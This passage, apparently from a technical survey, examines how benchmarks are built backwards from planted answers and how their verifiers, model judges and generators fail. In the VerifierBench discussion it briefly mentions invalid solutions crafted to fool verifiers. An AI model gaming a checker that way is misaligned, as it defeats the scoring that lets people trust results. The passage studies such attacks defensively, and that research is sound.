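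In a stricter method, a model reads the text without the answer key and lists the facts it finds, which are then compared with the key field by field. This can reveal altered values, values in the wrong field and additions, if the fields cover them. Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027) use the same check on filled-in forms instead of prose in *FormStruct-Bench*, which tests whether models can recover the structure of a form from a picture of it.

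People annotated 70 blank forms, and a pipeline filled each one with 100 sets of invented values. A model then read a picture of each filled form and reconstructed the form's structure, and a program compared the result with the answer key. Other automatic checks covered picture quality and whether the values were legible. Of the 7,000 forms, 6,801 passed on the first attempt and the other 199 passed after one retry.

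Human reviewers then examined the 1,100 forms in the test set, all of which had passed the automatic checks. They accepted 600 and corrected 500. If the test set is typical and every form the checks rejected was really faulty, the checks caught only about 6% of the faulty forms. Some of the corrections may have been minor or concerned details that the checks didn't cover. The round numbers also suggest that the same errors were repeated across versions of a form. The test set has 100 versions of each of 11 blank forms, so five faulty annotations would produce exactly 500 corrections, although Ban and colleagues don't break the figure down.

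Another result suggests that the comparison was not strict. The checking model had to do the same task as the tested models, and the best of those scored below 18% on the fine-grained measures of structure. Yet 97% of the forms passed the check at the first attempt. Unless the checking model was far better than the tested models, the check must have been looser than the benchmark's scoring or have covered less.

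Sometimes the text deliberately avoids the wording of the stored facts. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in its benchmark, CAME-Bench. A pipeline first plans a long conversation as a series of symbolic steps, such as adding a restaurant to an itinerary or rejecting a hotel. A language model turns the plan into dialogue, and a further step replaces some direct mentions with indirect ones. For example, a traveller may refer to "the dinner reservation I mentioned earlier" without naming the restaurant.

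Searching for the restaurant's name would fail here even if the text were perfect. The checker has to judge entailment, meaning whether the fact must be true if the text is true. A model can do this for paraphrases and indirect references, and the first of CHASE-QA's two document checks is a simple version of it. The result depends on how much text the model sees. On its own, a message confirming a table for seven o'clock entails the reservation, even if the traveller cancels it fifty messages later. A lenient model may also fill in a missing detail that seems obvious and approve a text that doesn't establish it. Because the model tests one stored fact at a time, it doesn't look for claims the text adds.

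### What a known answer key makes easier to check

A document can still disagree with its answer key when the key is written first, but the error then arises at a step where the key is already known. A point missing from a checklist extracted from an existing document is hard to find because nobody has written it down. When a model renders a document from a fixed key, a checker can test whether the document contains each stored fact. If a fact is missing, the pipeline can discard the document and have the model write another, which isn't possible with a real accountant's report.

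This advantage applies mainly to lost and altered facts. To find an addition, the checker must determine whether anything else in the document answers the question, which is as open-ended as looking for a point missing from an extracted checklist. The errors that Patel and colleagues found in CHASE-QA were additions.

Limiting what the documents are about makes it easier to search them for additions. Laban and colleagues know all 62 insights for a topic, so their checker can search each document for any that don't belong in it. It won't find an insight that the writing model has made up, but such an insight does less harm there because it is unlikely to appear in several documents.

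How much a check helps depends on how many faulty texts it catches. Let *e* be the share of texts that come out faulty and *d* the share of those that the checker detects. If the checker never rejects a sound text, and the pipeline replaces every rejected text until one passes, the faulty share of the finished texts is

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*).

With *e* = 20% and *d* = 90%, only 2.4% of the finished texts are faulty. With *d* = 50%, the figure is 11.1%.

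The checkers in these pipelines are mostly language models themselves, and not always the stronger ones.

| Pipeline | Writing model | Checking model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a Haystack, conversations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
| Summary of a Haystack, news | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| CHASE-QA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| WinSyn | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in separate calls |

Patel and colleagues argue that a weaker model can be good enough to check documents, because deciding whether a short document contains one point is much easier than writing or solving the whole item. That is plausible for catching lost facts, but to catch additions, the checker has to understand the question about as well as the writing model did. GPT-4o-mini missed the sentence about graphene even though it was easy to see. A model that checks its own work may also read an ambiguous sentence the same way it did when writing it.

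Retries can make this worse. Suppose a model gets a particular fact wrong every time and the checker misses the error in 10% of cases. After ten attempts, the chance that a faulty version has got through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This can hardly have mattered in Laban and colleagues' conversations, since so few chapters needed more than a few attempts. In a pipeline that needs many retries, dropping the fact would be safer.

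Patel and colleagues suggest using several checkers. This helps if the checkers make different mistakes, but it also requires deciding which to believe when they disagree. Zheng and colleagues had three models judge the same set of generated prompts, in which an outsider tries to extract private information. Two accepted 91.7% of the prompts and the third accepted 80.0%, so a benchmark checked by only one model would have differed noticeably depending on which was used. Strict checkers also tend to reject texts that state a fact subtly along with those that omit it, which leaves the easier texts.

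The results so far support a limited version of the argument. Six faulty items in 100 is a good result for answers with three or four points each, since an extractor that missed one point in ten would leave about a third of such answers incomplete. However, the people who reviewed CHASE-QA had also built it, and they could have overlooked additions as GPT-4o-mini did. In FormStruct-Bench, nearly half of the test forms needed correction after passing every automatic check, so a known answer key does not guarantee that a model will notice a fault. But the reviewers there corrected all 500 forms without discarding any.

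## One-to-one pairing, determinism and scoring

A score can be misleading even when every document agrees with the answer key. A model may lose several points for one mistake, be marked wrong for a correct answer that the author didn't store, or get a different score when a different model judges it. These risks depend on how the author links requirements to verifiers and how each verifier reaches its decision.

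Xiao and colleagues say that LongWeave's constraints and verifiers have a "deterministic one-to-one relationship". Each constraint has exactly one verifier, and no two constraints share a verifier. In the furniture shop example, the request for total sales is paired only with "100".

One-to-one pairing lets anyone trace a lost point to one requirement. Partial credit is the share of requirements that the report meets. If a report with three requirements wrongly names Adams as the best seller, the task's author can see that this error lost a third of the score, whereas a teacher's mark of 67% wouldn't show what was wrong. The author can also make an item longer by adding pairs, as LongWeave's scripts do when the target length rises.

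Adding pairs doesn't always make an item harder. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. Its expected coverage is 90% with either ten or forty pairs, but its chance of meeting every requirement falls from 35% to 1.5%. Coverage falls only if the extra pairs interfere with each other, for instance because the model forgets early facts while it writes about later ones.

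Even when each point traces to one requirement, a single error can lose several points. If a model misreads Baker's 30 desks as 20, it will report 90 for total sales, 35 for Baker and 50 for desks, and lose all three points. The sample questions in LongWeave's sales task have the same weakness, because the answers about the top seller and the top product both include a share of total sales.

A verifier can hold several facts even when pairing is one-to-one. In the sales task, one stored answer gives the top seller's name, revenue and share of the total, and the judge has to return a single "true" or "false" for all three. The judge's instructions allow numbers that are "reasonably close", but they don't cover a report that gets the name and revenue right and omits the share.

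### Style rules without a single correct rewrite

Pairing works well in LongWeave's news task when the style rule is narrow. Almost the only way to correct "7 apples" is to write "seven apples". But one of the ten rule categories, "clarity and brevity", is broader. It tells writers to avoid long or complex sentences and use simple language.

The sample item is about glowing forests in an invented country named Aurora. One statement filed under clarity and brevity is a 26-word sentence saying that the initiative, launched by Aurora, uses genetically modified plants to emit light, reduce energy consumption and combat climate change. A writer could split this into two sentences, drop the clause about who launched the initiative, or write "glowing plants". All are reasonable, but the verifier stores only one corrected version. The judge sees that version next to the general rules, so a strict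 judge may reject other good rewrites, and a lenient one may accept the original sentence unchanged. A writer who shortens the statement also risks losing the point for including it if the judge decides too little of it is left.

The statements also overlap. Another one, filed under punctuation, says that Aurora's initiative uses glowing trees to reduce energy consumption and combat climate change. Two statements explain that proteins from deep-sea organisms make the trees glow at night, and two report better air quality, more tourism and less wildlife. A good editor would merge each pair, but the safest way to score is to include both versions. The sample output does this in its first paragraph, where consecutive sentences explain the proteins twice.

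Some of the rules contradict each other. Under the number rules, "seven apples" and "8 years old" are both correct, because ages always take numerals. But the "overall consistency" category gives mixing "seven" and "8" as an example of an error. Under the punctuation rules, a capital follows a colon only if it starts a full sentence or a proper noun, but the example of correct usage is "The following: Rules." The judge receives the relevant rules with every article, so these mistakes can affect many items. Overall consistency also includes smooth transitions between paragraphs, which are a property of the whole article rather than of any one statement.

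### One answer, the only answer, all the answers

An author who plants an answer can easily assume too much about it. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question, given the material, and let *K* be the set of answers in the key. An author might want three guarantees:

- Existence: *A* contains at least one answer.
- Uniqueness: *A* contains exactly one answer.
- Completeness: every answer in *A* is also in *K*.

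Planting an answer guarantees that a correct answer exists, provided that the material really contains it, but the material may contain other correct answers too. Suppose the item writer gives Baker 15 lamps in the shop item and asks who sold 15 lamps. Cole also sold 15 in the table printed earlier, so a model that answers "Cole" is right but gets no credit. If the question asks for every seller who sold 15 lamps, having two correct names is no longer a problem, but a key that lists only Baker is incomplete.

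To show that an answer is unique or complete, the author has to rule out every other answer. This is possible when the hidden state is closed, meaning that it records everything the question could be about and anything missing from it counts as false. The shop has only three sellers, so a program can check them all. PhantomWiki's queries do the same for a whole fictional population, but BrowseComp's writers can't do it for the web. A closed state helps only if the text adds no facts to it. When GPT-4o mentioned graphene in a CHASE-QA document, it added a correct answer that wasn't in the key.

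The other way is to search. If a puzzle has a limited number of positions, a program can explore all of them. A solver can also find one solution, exclude it and look for another. If there is none, the solution is unique.

Many tasks don't need a unique answer, because a program can recognise any correct one. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, half of which ask for a concrete object such as a colouring or a tiling. One, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a square grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The original grid is 2,025 squares wide, but the construction task uses a grid 25 squares wide, for which the reference formula, *n* + 2√*n* − 3, gives a minimum of 32 tiles. A program can check any proposed tiling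 by counting the tiles, looking for overlaps and finding the uncovered squares, so the model's tiling doesn't have to match the author's.

A checking program of this kind replaces the list *K* with a set of conditions. Completeness then depends on whether the conditions are right. It also becomes easy to overlook whether a correct answer exists, because the program can reject wrong answers even if no one has seen a correct one.

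### Puzzles with no solution

This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known Apple paper in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each kind gradually larger. They reported that accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size, and many readers took this as evidence that such models can't really reason.

In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat can't cross empty. The model lists who is in the boat on each crossing, and a simulator carries out the moves and stops at the first illegal one. Scoring is exact and needs no stored solution.

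Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs of people, and a three-person boat for more pairs. Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat. Every attempt at a puzzle with that many pairs had to fail, however well the model reasoned.

Lawsen relies on a proof about an older puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries where both are present. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, shows that the puzzle has no solution for six or more of each with a three-seat boat, or for four of each with a two-seat boat. An exhaustive search settles the two-seat case. There are 26 permitted states, four of which no move can reach or leave. The other 22 form two groups of 11 with no move between them, and the start is in one group and the goal in the other.

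The proof that the older puzzle has no solution also covers Apple's version. Wherever there is an agent, every actor present must have their own agent with them, so agents are never outnumbered. This satisfies the missionaries' rule, so any solution to Apple's puzzle would also solve the older one.

Lawsen also writes that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but quotes no River Crossing output in which a model did so. Some models may instead have proposed illegal moves, which the simulator also scored as zero.

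In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply, they say these puzzles would need a boat for four, which would change the nature of the problem, but they don't call them impossible. They maintain their conclusion because most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, typically made only about four valid moves before its first mistake.

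*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles (*k* ≥ 4 or *n* ≤ 2*k* − 1) and running each one ten times. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with four and five pairs in a boat for three.

The large puzzle is easy for its size because a four-seat boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this step moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. A three-seat boat allows no such routine, so the model has to search. The rerun therefore supports part of each side's case. The impossible puzzles made the collapse look more complete than it was, but some small, solvable ones were still hard for a strong model of the time.

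Trying to write a reference solution would have exposed the problem, because none exists for six pairs. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* asks benchmark authors to verify that each task is solvable and to include a program that solves all of them. A later study of the same puzzle, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), did check solvability. Its generator varies the boat's capacity, and its preliminary analysis found the same limits of five pairs for three seats and three pairs for two.

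### The same output under different judges

Item construction is deterministic if the same settings and random seed always produce the same item, and scoring is deterministic if the same output always gets the same score. LongWeave's scripts construct items deterministically for most of its tasks, but four of the seven tasks use a model judge, so their scores depend on the judge.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by having six models judge outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 samples.

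| Judge | Code fixing | Biography | Sales report | News article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.64 | 59.86 | 13.52 | 19.95 | 31.75 |
| GPT-4o | 40.96 | 60.13 | 11.70 | 28.88 | 31.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.76 | 60.66 | 13.93 | 20.29 | 30.56 |
| o3-mini | 45.20 | 59.87 | 13.60 | 10.40 | 30.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 57.88 | 21.71 | 10.67 | 24.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.53 | 58.01 | 13.70 | 10.39 | 23.27 |

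The code-fixing score ranges from 51.64 to 0.76 depending on the judge, even though Flake8 does the style checking. Before that exact check, the judge only gives a yes/no answer on whether the output is a relevant and complete attempt to fix the program. The two smaller Qwen judges must have answered "no" almost every time, or given answers that the scoring script couldn't read, which brought the score down almost to zero.

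One model's news score ranges from 10.39 to 28.88 depending on the judge. That range is almost as wide as the 20-point gap between the best and worst models on this task in LongWeave's main results. Biography scores hardly changed, probably because it is much easier to agree on whether a text mentions a birth year than on whether a sentence is clear and brief.

The similar totals that Xiao and colleagues emphasise are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. With DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges, the totals lie within two points of each other, with a variance of 0.45, but each total is an average over seven tasks, three of which don't use a judge. Over the four judged tasks alone, the three judges' averages are 36.2, 35.4 and 32.3. Large differences on individual tasks also cancel out in the average, since GPT-4o's score is almost 11 points below DeepSeek-V3's on code and 9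 points above it on news.

The total with o3-mini as judge may be wrong. Multiplying a total by seven and subtracting the four judged scores gives the sum of the other three task scores, which shouldn't depend on the judge. That sum is about 77 with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o but 82 with o3-mini. If it were 77 with o3-mini too, o3-mini's total would be 29.5 and the three judges' totals would span 2.3 points.

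A judge that is strict with every model would do little harm to a ranking. But Xiao and colleagues tested only one model's outputs, so their experiment can't show whether the judges would rank models in the same order.

Storing the answer in advance makes a judge's work easier when the answer is definite. Chen, Dong and colleagues had judges read long chains of reasoning and decide whether the final answer was correct. With the reference answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 60% to 89% and GPT-4o-mini's from 40% to 80%, though even the best of these judges was still wrong in about one case in nine. References were less dependable for judging quality. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by content, it agreed with the experts 33% of the time without a reference and 23% with one.

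Model judges are also slow. In Xiao and colleagues' timing test, rule-based checks took at most a hundredth of a second per item. The model judge took 87 seconds to score a news article at the 1k setting and 1,439 seconds at 8k, about 44 times as long as Llama-3.1-8B took to write the 8k article. At that speed, scoring one model's 200 longest articles would take 80 hours, or 16 hours with the five parallel threads they used in the main evaluation. The 8k figure comes from a single article and may be unusual, since the 4k article took only 156 seconds.

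### Facts left out and facts made up

Checking an output against a list of planted facts can reveal omissions but not fabrications, because the verifiers are written before the model produces the output. In LongWeave's biography task, for example, the judge checks only whether facts are present, although the paper mentions a penalty for fabrication. Similarly, in the sales task, a report that answers all 20 questions correctly would lose no points for adding an invented claim that customer complaints fell by 12%.

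The length requirement in the sample biography prompt even encourages models to make up facts. The prompt asks for about 1,024 words based only on seven listed facts, which is nearly 150 words per fact if the sample shows the complete prompt. A model that covers all seven and makes up 21 more scores 100%, although only a quarter of its claims are supported.

To catch this, a grader would have to start from the claims in the output, as FActScore does. The hidden state would be a good source to check them against, because it is small and its contents are certain. But a claim can follow from the triples without being listed among them. For example, the dates in the graph imply that Cathy Allen was active in the nineteenth century, but no triple contains that statement. The grader would therefore have to judge what follows from the facts, which for free prose usually requires another model.

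### Checks written entirely in code

Some benchmarks avoid model judges by including only requirements that a program can test. The best-known early example is IFEval, which researchers at Google published in 2023. It has about 540 prompts and uses short functions to check 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, or ending with a given phrase.

Even checks this simple can reject good answers. If a model writes "Sure, here is your letter" before an otherwise correct letter, it fails a check on how the text must begin. IFEval therefore reports a loose score alongside the strict one. For the loose score, the program tries removing formatting marks, the first line and the last line in various combinations, and accepts the answer if any version passes.

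By 2025 the top models scored so well on IFEval that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI suspected overfitting to its 25 types of instruction. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new constraints, each with its own checking function. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on the new constraints.

Both benchmarks give the same score every time, but they mainly measure form. A 400-word text without commas passes even if it is nonsense. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check more substantial work, with agents editing spreadsheets, presentations, Word files and PDFs. Each of its 210 tasks has a program that opens the finished file and makes three kinds of check. Structural checks confirm, for example, that the file still contains a working formula rather than only the number it produced. Keyword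 checks look for required content but allow different wording. Preservation checks confirm that the agent hasn't altered parts of the file it should have left alone, which is one way to detect unwanted additions.

Reliable scoring doesn't strictly require determinism. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, include tasks in which an agent has to convince a program that two networks have different structures. The program secretly picks one of the networks and relabels its points at random, and the agent has to say which one it was. A capable agent can always do this when the structures differ, but can only guess when they are the same. Guessing correctly for 23 rounds happens about once in 8.4 million attempts, the highest error rate Shu and colleagues allow. Although the program makes random choices, its verdict is far more trustworthy than a model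 judge's.

### Testing the verifiers

A checking program can have bugs, and it will make the same errors every time it runs. The simplest test is to run it on an answer known to be correct. Zhang, Luo and colleagues keep a construction problem only if its program accepts the reference solution, and people then check whether the program is strict enough and covers all the conditions.

Shu and colleagues also submit invalid proofs to check that the program rejects them. They then give GPT-5.6 Sol the reference solution and the hidden trick behind the problem, and drop the item if the model can't complete the proof within ten minutes. This also catches items that have a solution, but one the agent can't deliver through the interface or in the time available.

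Jiang and colleagues tested their verifier programs by damaging 36 passing outputs in 180 ways, for instance by deleting content or breaking the file's structure. The programs caught 174 of these changes. A doctoral student in computer science also judged a sample of 128 outputs by hand and agreed with the programs on 122. Of the other six, the programs had wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected three.

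If the verifiers are wrong about 5% of the time, they would make about ten wrong decisions in a run of 210 tasks. That error rate comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The two best agents in DocOps, based on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, passed 67.1% and 66.2% of the tasks. They differ by only two tasks, which is too few to tell which is better given the verifiers' errors. Larger differences are more reliable, especially as the two kinds of error were equally common and should partly cancel out.

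Damaging good outputs tests whether a verifier rejects bad work, but not whether it accepts good work that looks different from the reference. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) test both in *VerifierBench*. They took 267 tasks, with their original verifiers, from seven existing agent benchmarks. For each task, they collected a set of solutions and labelled each one valid or invalid before running any verifier. The valid solutions include the reference, versions of it with cosmetic changes, and solutions that use a different approach. The invalid ones include ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

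A label that follows from construction sounds certain, but Yin and colleagues treat it as fallible. A change meant to break a solution may leave it valid, just as an injected fault may not break the requirement that its author had in mind. They treat the original verifiers as fallible too. Their audit has six parts:

- They run the verifier on every solution and compare its decision with the label.
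- They run it again from the same starting point to see whether the decision changes.
- They record which version of the verifier and of the solution produced each decision.
- They look for solutions that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
- They make sure that the set of solutions would expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference.
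- They alter one check inside the verifier and see whether any decision changes. If none does, no solution in the set tests that check.

When a label and a verifier disagree, the researchers go back to the task's requirements to find out which is wrong. They note that agreement doesn't prove either is right, since both could come from the same misreading.

The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks (17%) because of faults in the original benchmarks. It removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. It removed five more because their answer keys conflicted with the rules on default values. People had been using these benchmarks to compare models, and the scoring was fully automatic and repeatable.

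Yin and colleagues used the remaining 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions to test how well models write verifiers themselves. This matters for any pipeline in which a model generates both the task and its checking code. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 19 models in the main comparison. Its verifiers rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. All the other models' verifiers were also better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

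In one task, an agent had to process a credit card request. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tested the verifier on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query either, and the model never managed to confirm that any correct solution would pass.

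Such verifiers can score well on a test of security. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Running each of these verifiers on a single correct solution would have exposed the fault. The models in the experiment didn't have a correct solution, but an author who builds an item from its answer does, and can run the verifier on it with almost no extra effort. This check won't catch a verifier that accepts only the planted answer. To catch that, someone has to think of other correct solutions.

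## How building from the answer changes the problems and their difficulty

Even when its answers and verifiers are correct, a benchmark built backwards can contain a different mix of problems from one built forwards. Suppose an item asks for any seller in the furniture shop who sold exactly 15 lamps. An author working forwards draws tables at random, keeps those in which somebody sold 15 lamps, and looks up the names. An author working backwards picks a seller and then draws a random table in which that seller sold 15. A table in which both Baker and Cole sold 15 can result from picking either of them, so working backwards produces it twice as often as a table with one right answer. That table is also an easier problem, because a guess is twice as likely to be right.

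### Planting a solution in 3-SAT

Computer scientists have studied this effect closely in 3-SAT, a logic problem they use to compare solvers, programs that search for solutions. A 3-SAT formula has *n* variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, meaning variables with or without a "not", and at least one of the three must be true. For example, the clause "x or not-y or z" rules out only the case where x is false, y is true and z is false. A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied.

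Many solvers can find solutions but can't prove that none exists, so when one fails on a random formula, it may have missed a solution or there may be none. Exhaustive search can determine which, but only for small formulas. Authors therefore plant a solution by choosing a random assignment *A* and then drawing random clauses, rejecting any that *A* violates.

Every assignment satisfies the same number *N* of possible formulas of a given length, and there are 2ⁿ assignments. Each solution of a formula *F* therefore adds 1/(2ⁿ*N*) to the chance of producing it. If *S*(*F*) is the number of solutions, the total is

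*P*(*F*) = *S*(*F*) / (2ⁿ*N*).

Picking a solution first and then a random formula that it satisfies makes a formula with a thousand solutions a thousand times as likely to appear as a formula with one. *Going after the k-SAT Threshold* (2012) contrasts this with drawing a formula first and then one of its solutions, which doesn't favour formulas with many solutions.

Planting also biases the literals toward the hidden assignment *A*. There are eight ways to place "not" on a clause's three variables, and *A* violates one of the resulting clauses. Of the other seven, three have one literal that is true under *A*, three have two, and one has three. That makes 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12 true literals out of 21, so a literal agrees with *A* with probability 4/7. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) points out that a majority count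 can then find *A*, especially when there are many clauses. For each variable, the solver counts the appearances with and without "not" and chooses the value that makes more of them true.

Random formulas are hardest at about 4.25 clauses per variable. At that ratio, a variable appears about 13 times, and the value that most of its appearances favor is right about 70% of the time. With 500 appearances, it is right 99.9% of the time. Extra clauses make the hidden solution easier to infer, even though they also leave fewer solutions, which ought to make the search harder.

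### Removing the trace

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed also rejecting any clause violated by the complement of *A*, the assignment that gives every variable the opposite value. This simple repair removes the clause type with three true literals. The remaining six types have 9 true literals out of 18, so the majority count no longer gives any information about *A*. Both *A* and its complement are solutions, and their effects on the count cancel out.

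They tested the repair on four solvers. One of them, zChaff, needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer search steps on formulas with a single hidden assignment than on formulas with a hidden pair, which were almost as hard for it as ordinary random ones. But all three kinds were about equally hard for Satz, because it always tries "false" first and so doesn't use the majority. A leak in the test problems can therefore change how solvers rank, since it helps only the solvers that use it.

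The repair didn't work against every method. A year later, Jia and colleagues noted that WalkSAT, a solver that starts from a random assignment and flips variables one at a time, solves the paired formulas in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Once a few variables happen to match one of the hidden assignments more than the other, WalkSAT's flips bring the variables that share clauses with them closer to that assignment too.

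Jia and colleagues instead hid a single assignment and gave each clause with *t* true literals a weight of *q*ᵗ, where *q* is below 1, so clauses with more true literals are less likely. At *q* ≈ 0.618, literals agree with *A* exactly half the time. The table compares the three methods, using values calculated from these rules.

| | Single assignment | Assignment and complement | Weighted clauses |
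|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with one true literal | 42.9% | 50% | 57.3% |
| Clauses with two | 42.9% | 50% | 35.4% |
| Clauses with three | 14.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Literals that agree with *A* | 57.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs within a clause where one literal is true and the other false | 57.1% | 66.7% | 61.8% |

WalkSAT's running time on the weighted formulas grew exponentially with their size. When *q* is even smaller, most literals disagree with *A*, so a solver that follows the majority searches in the wrong direction. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive. With *q* at 0.4 and more than about five clauses per variable, WalkSAT usually failed even on formulas with only 200 variables. These formulas are hard for the usual strategies but not necessarily hard in general, because a programmer who knew how they were made could write a solver that follows the minority.

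The last row of the table shows that the weighted formulas still contain a pattern, because the figure would be 50% if the clauses were unrelated to *A*. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) proves that an efficient algorithm can use such patterns to recover the assignment. If the smallest biased groups of literals have *r* members, where *r* is at least 2, on the order of *n*^(*r*/2) log *n* clauses are enough. For pairs, that is only slightly more than proportional to *n*.

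Later work aimed for "quiet" planting, where the problem shows as little sign of the hidden solution as possible. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) argues that with suitable weights and not too many clauses, planted formulas have the same distribution as ordinary random ones. The argument uses methods from physics that lack a full proof. For some other problems, such as colouring a network so that linked points get different colours, *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) finds that the obvious way of planting is already quiet in most respects.

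Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) extend quiet planting to several solutions at chosen distances from each other in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*. They prove that a broad class of statistical algorithms would need very many queries to tell the resulting formulas from random ones. A program run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested new solvers on these formulas, which were among the hardest in the project. But their regular structure resembles a system of linear equations, so Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for such systems, can solve them unless whoever builds the task adds noise.

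### Integrals made by differentiating

Comparing hand-written solvers on planted formulas can give misleading results. A model that learns from examples can also pick up patterns that come from the generator, as Lample and Charton (2019) found in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* when they trained small neural networks to find integrals.

Integration is hard to do but easy to check, because differentiating the answer must give back the original function. Lample and Charton generated solved problems in three ways:

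- Forwards, they wrote random functions, had the algebra program SymPy integrate them, and dropped those it couldn't solve.
- Backwards, they wrote a random function, differentiated it, and used the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer.
- By parts, they used the rule ∫*Fg* = *FG* − ∫*fG*, where *f* and *g* are the derivatives of *F* and *G*, to get a new integral from one they already had.

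Differentiation usually makes expressions longer. The backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while the forward problems averaged 19 and their answers 50. The backward method almost never produces a simple problem like *x*³ sin(*x*), because its answer has 15 operators and is very unlikely to come up at random.

The next table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved. A model could propose 50 answers and got credit if any was right.

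| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

A model trained on backward problems solved nearly all other backward problems it was tested on but failed almost three quarters of the forward ones. Lample and Charton explain that the model had learned that integrals tend to be shorter than the original function, which is false for the forward problems.

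The direction also affects comparisons with other software. In the paper's best-known result, the model beat Mathematica by 99.6% to 84.0% on 500 backward integration problems, with Mathematica limited to 30 seconds per problem. SymPy solved only 30% of the backward test. The forward test contains only problems SymPy can integrate, so SymPy can solve all of them, while the backward-trained model solved 27.5%. Either SymPy or the model can therefore look far better than the other, depending on the test's direction.

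Training on all three kinds closed the gap, but *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that the model may only have learned all the generators' patterns. It also argues that the training and test expressions are far too similar, which could have inflated the scores within each direction but can't explain the sharp drop from one direction to the other. Today's language models learn from much more varied text and would probably be less affected, but the two tests would still contain different problems.

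### Why an answer that is easy to check isn't enough

Integration and 3-SAT both have answers that are easy to check, but easy checking doesn't guarantee that a benchmark author can produce hard problems along with their answers. Impagliazzo (1995) explains why in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. He imagines a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to present the answer to the class afterwards, so he needs a hard problem that comes with its solution.

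This is possible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs. Grouse picks a secret *x*, computes *y* = *f*(*x*) using such a function, and asks Gauss for any input that gives *y*. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Grouse can do this quickly, but there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes efficiently.

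One-way functions are also necessary. Suppose Grouse has an efficient program that turns random bits into a problem and its answer. If no one-way functions exist, Gauss can work back from the problem to some string of bits that would have produced it. He then runs Grouse's program on those bits to get the answer. His bits may differ from Grouse's, but the answer is still correct because the program only produces correct answers.

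Checkability alone guarantees much less. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving every 3-SAT formula would yield one for every problem whose answers are easy to check. But this concerns only the worst case, and nearly all the instances an author generates can still be easy, as with naively planted 3-SAT. Impagliazzo also describes a possible world, which he calls Pessiland, where anyone can easily generate hard problems but nobody can generate them together with their answers.

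Language model benchmarks only have to be hard for current models, not for every efficient algorithm. PhantomWiki's questions, for example, are trivial for a program with access to the database of facts but hard for a model that has to piece the facts together from articles.

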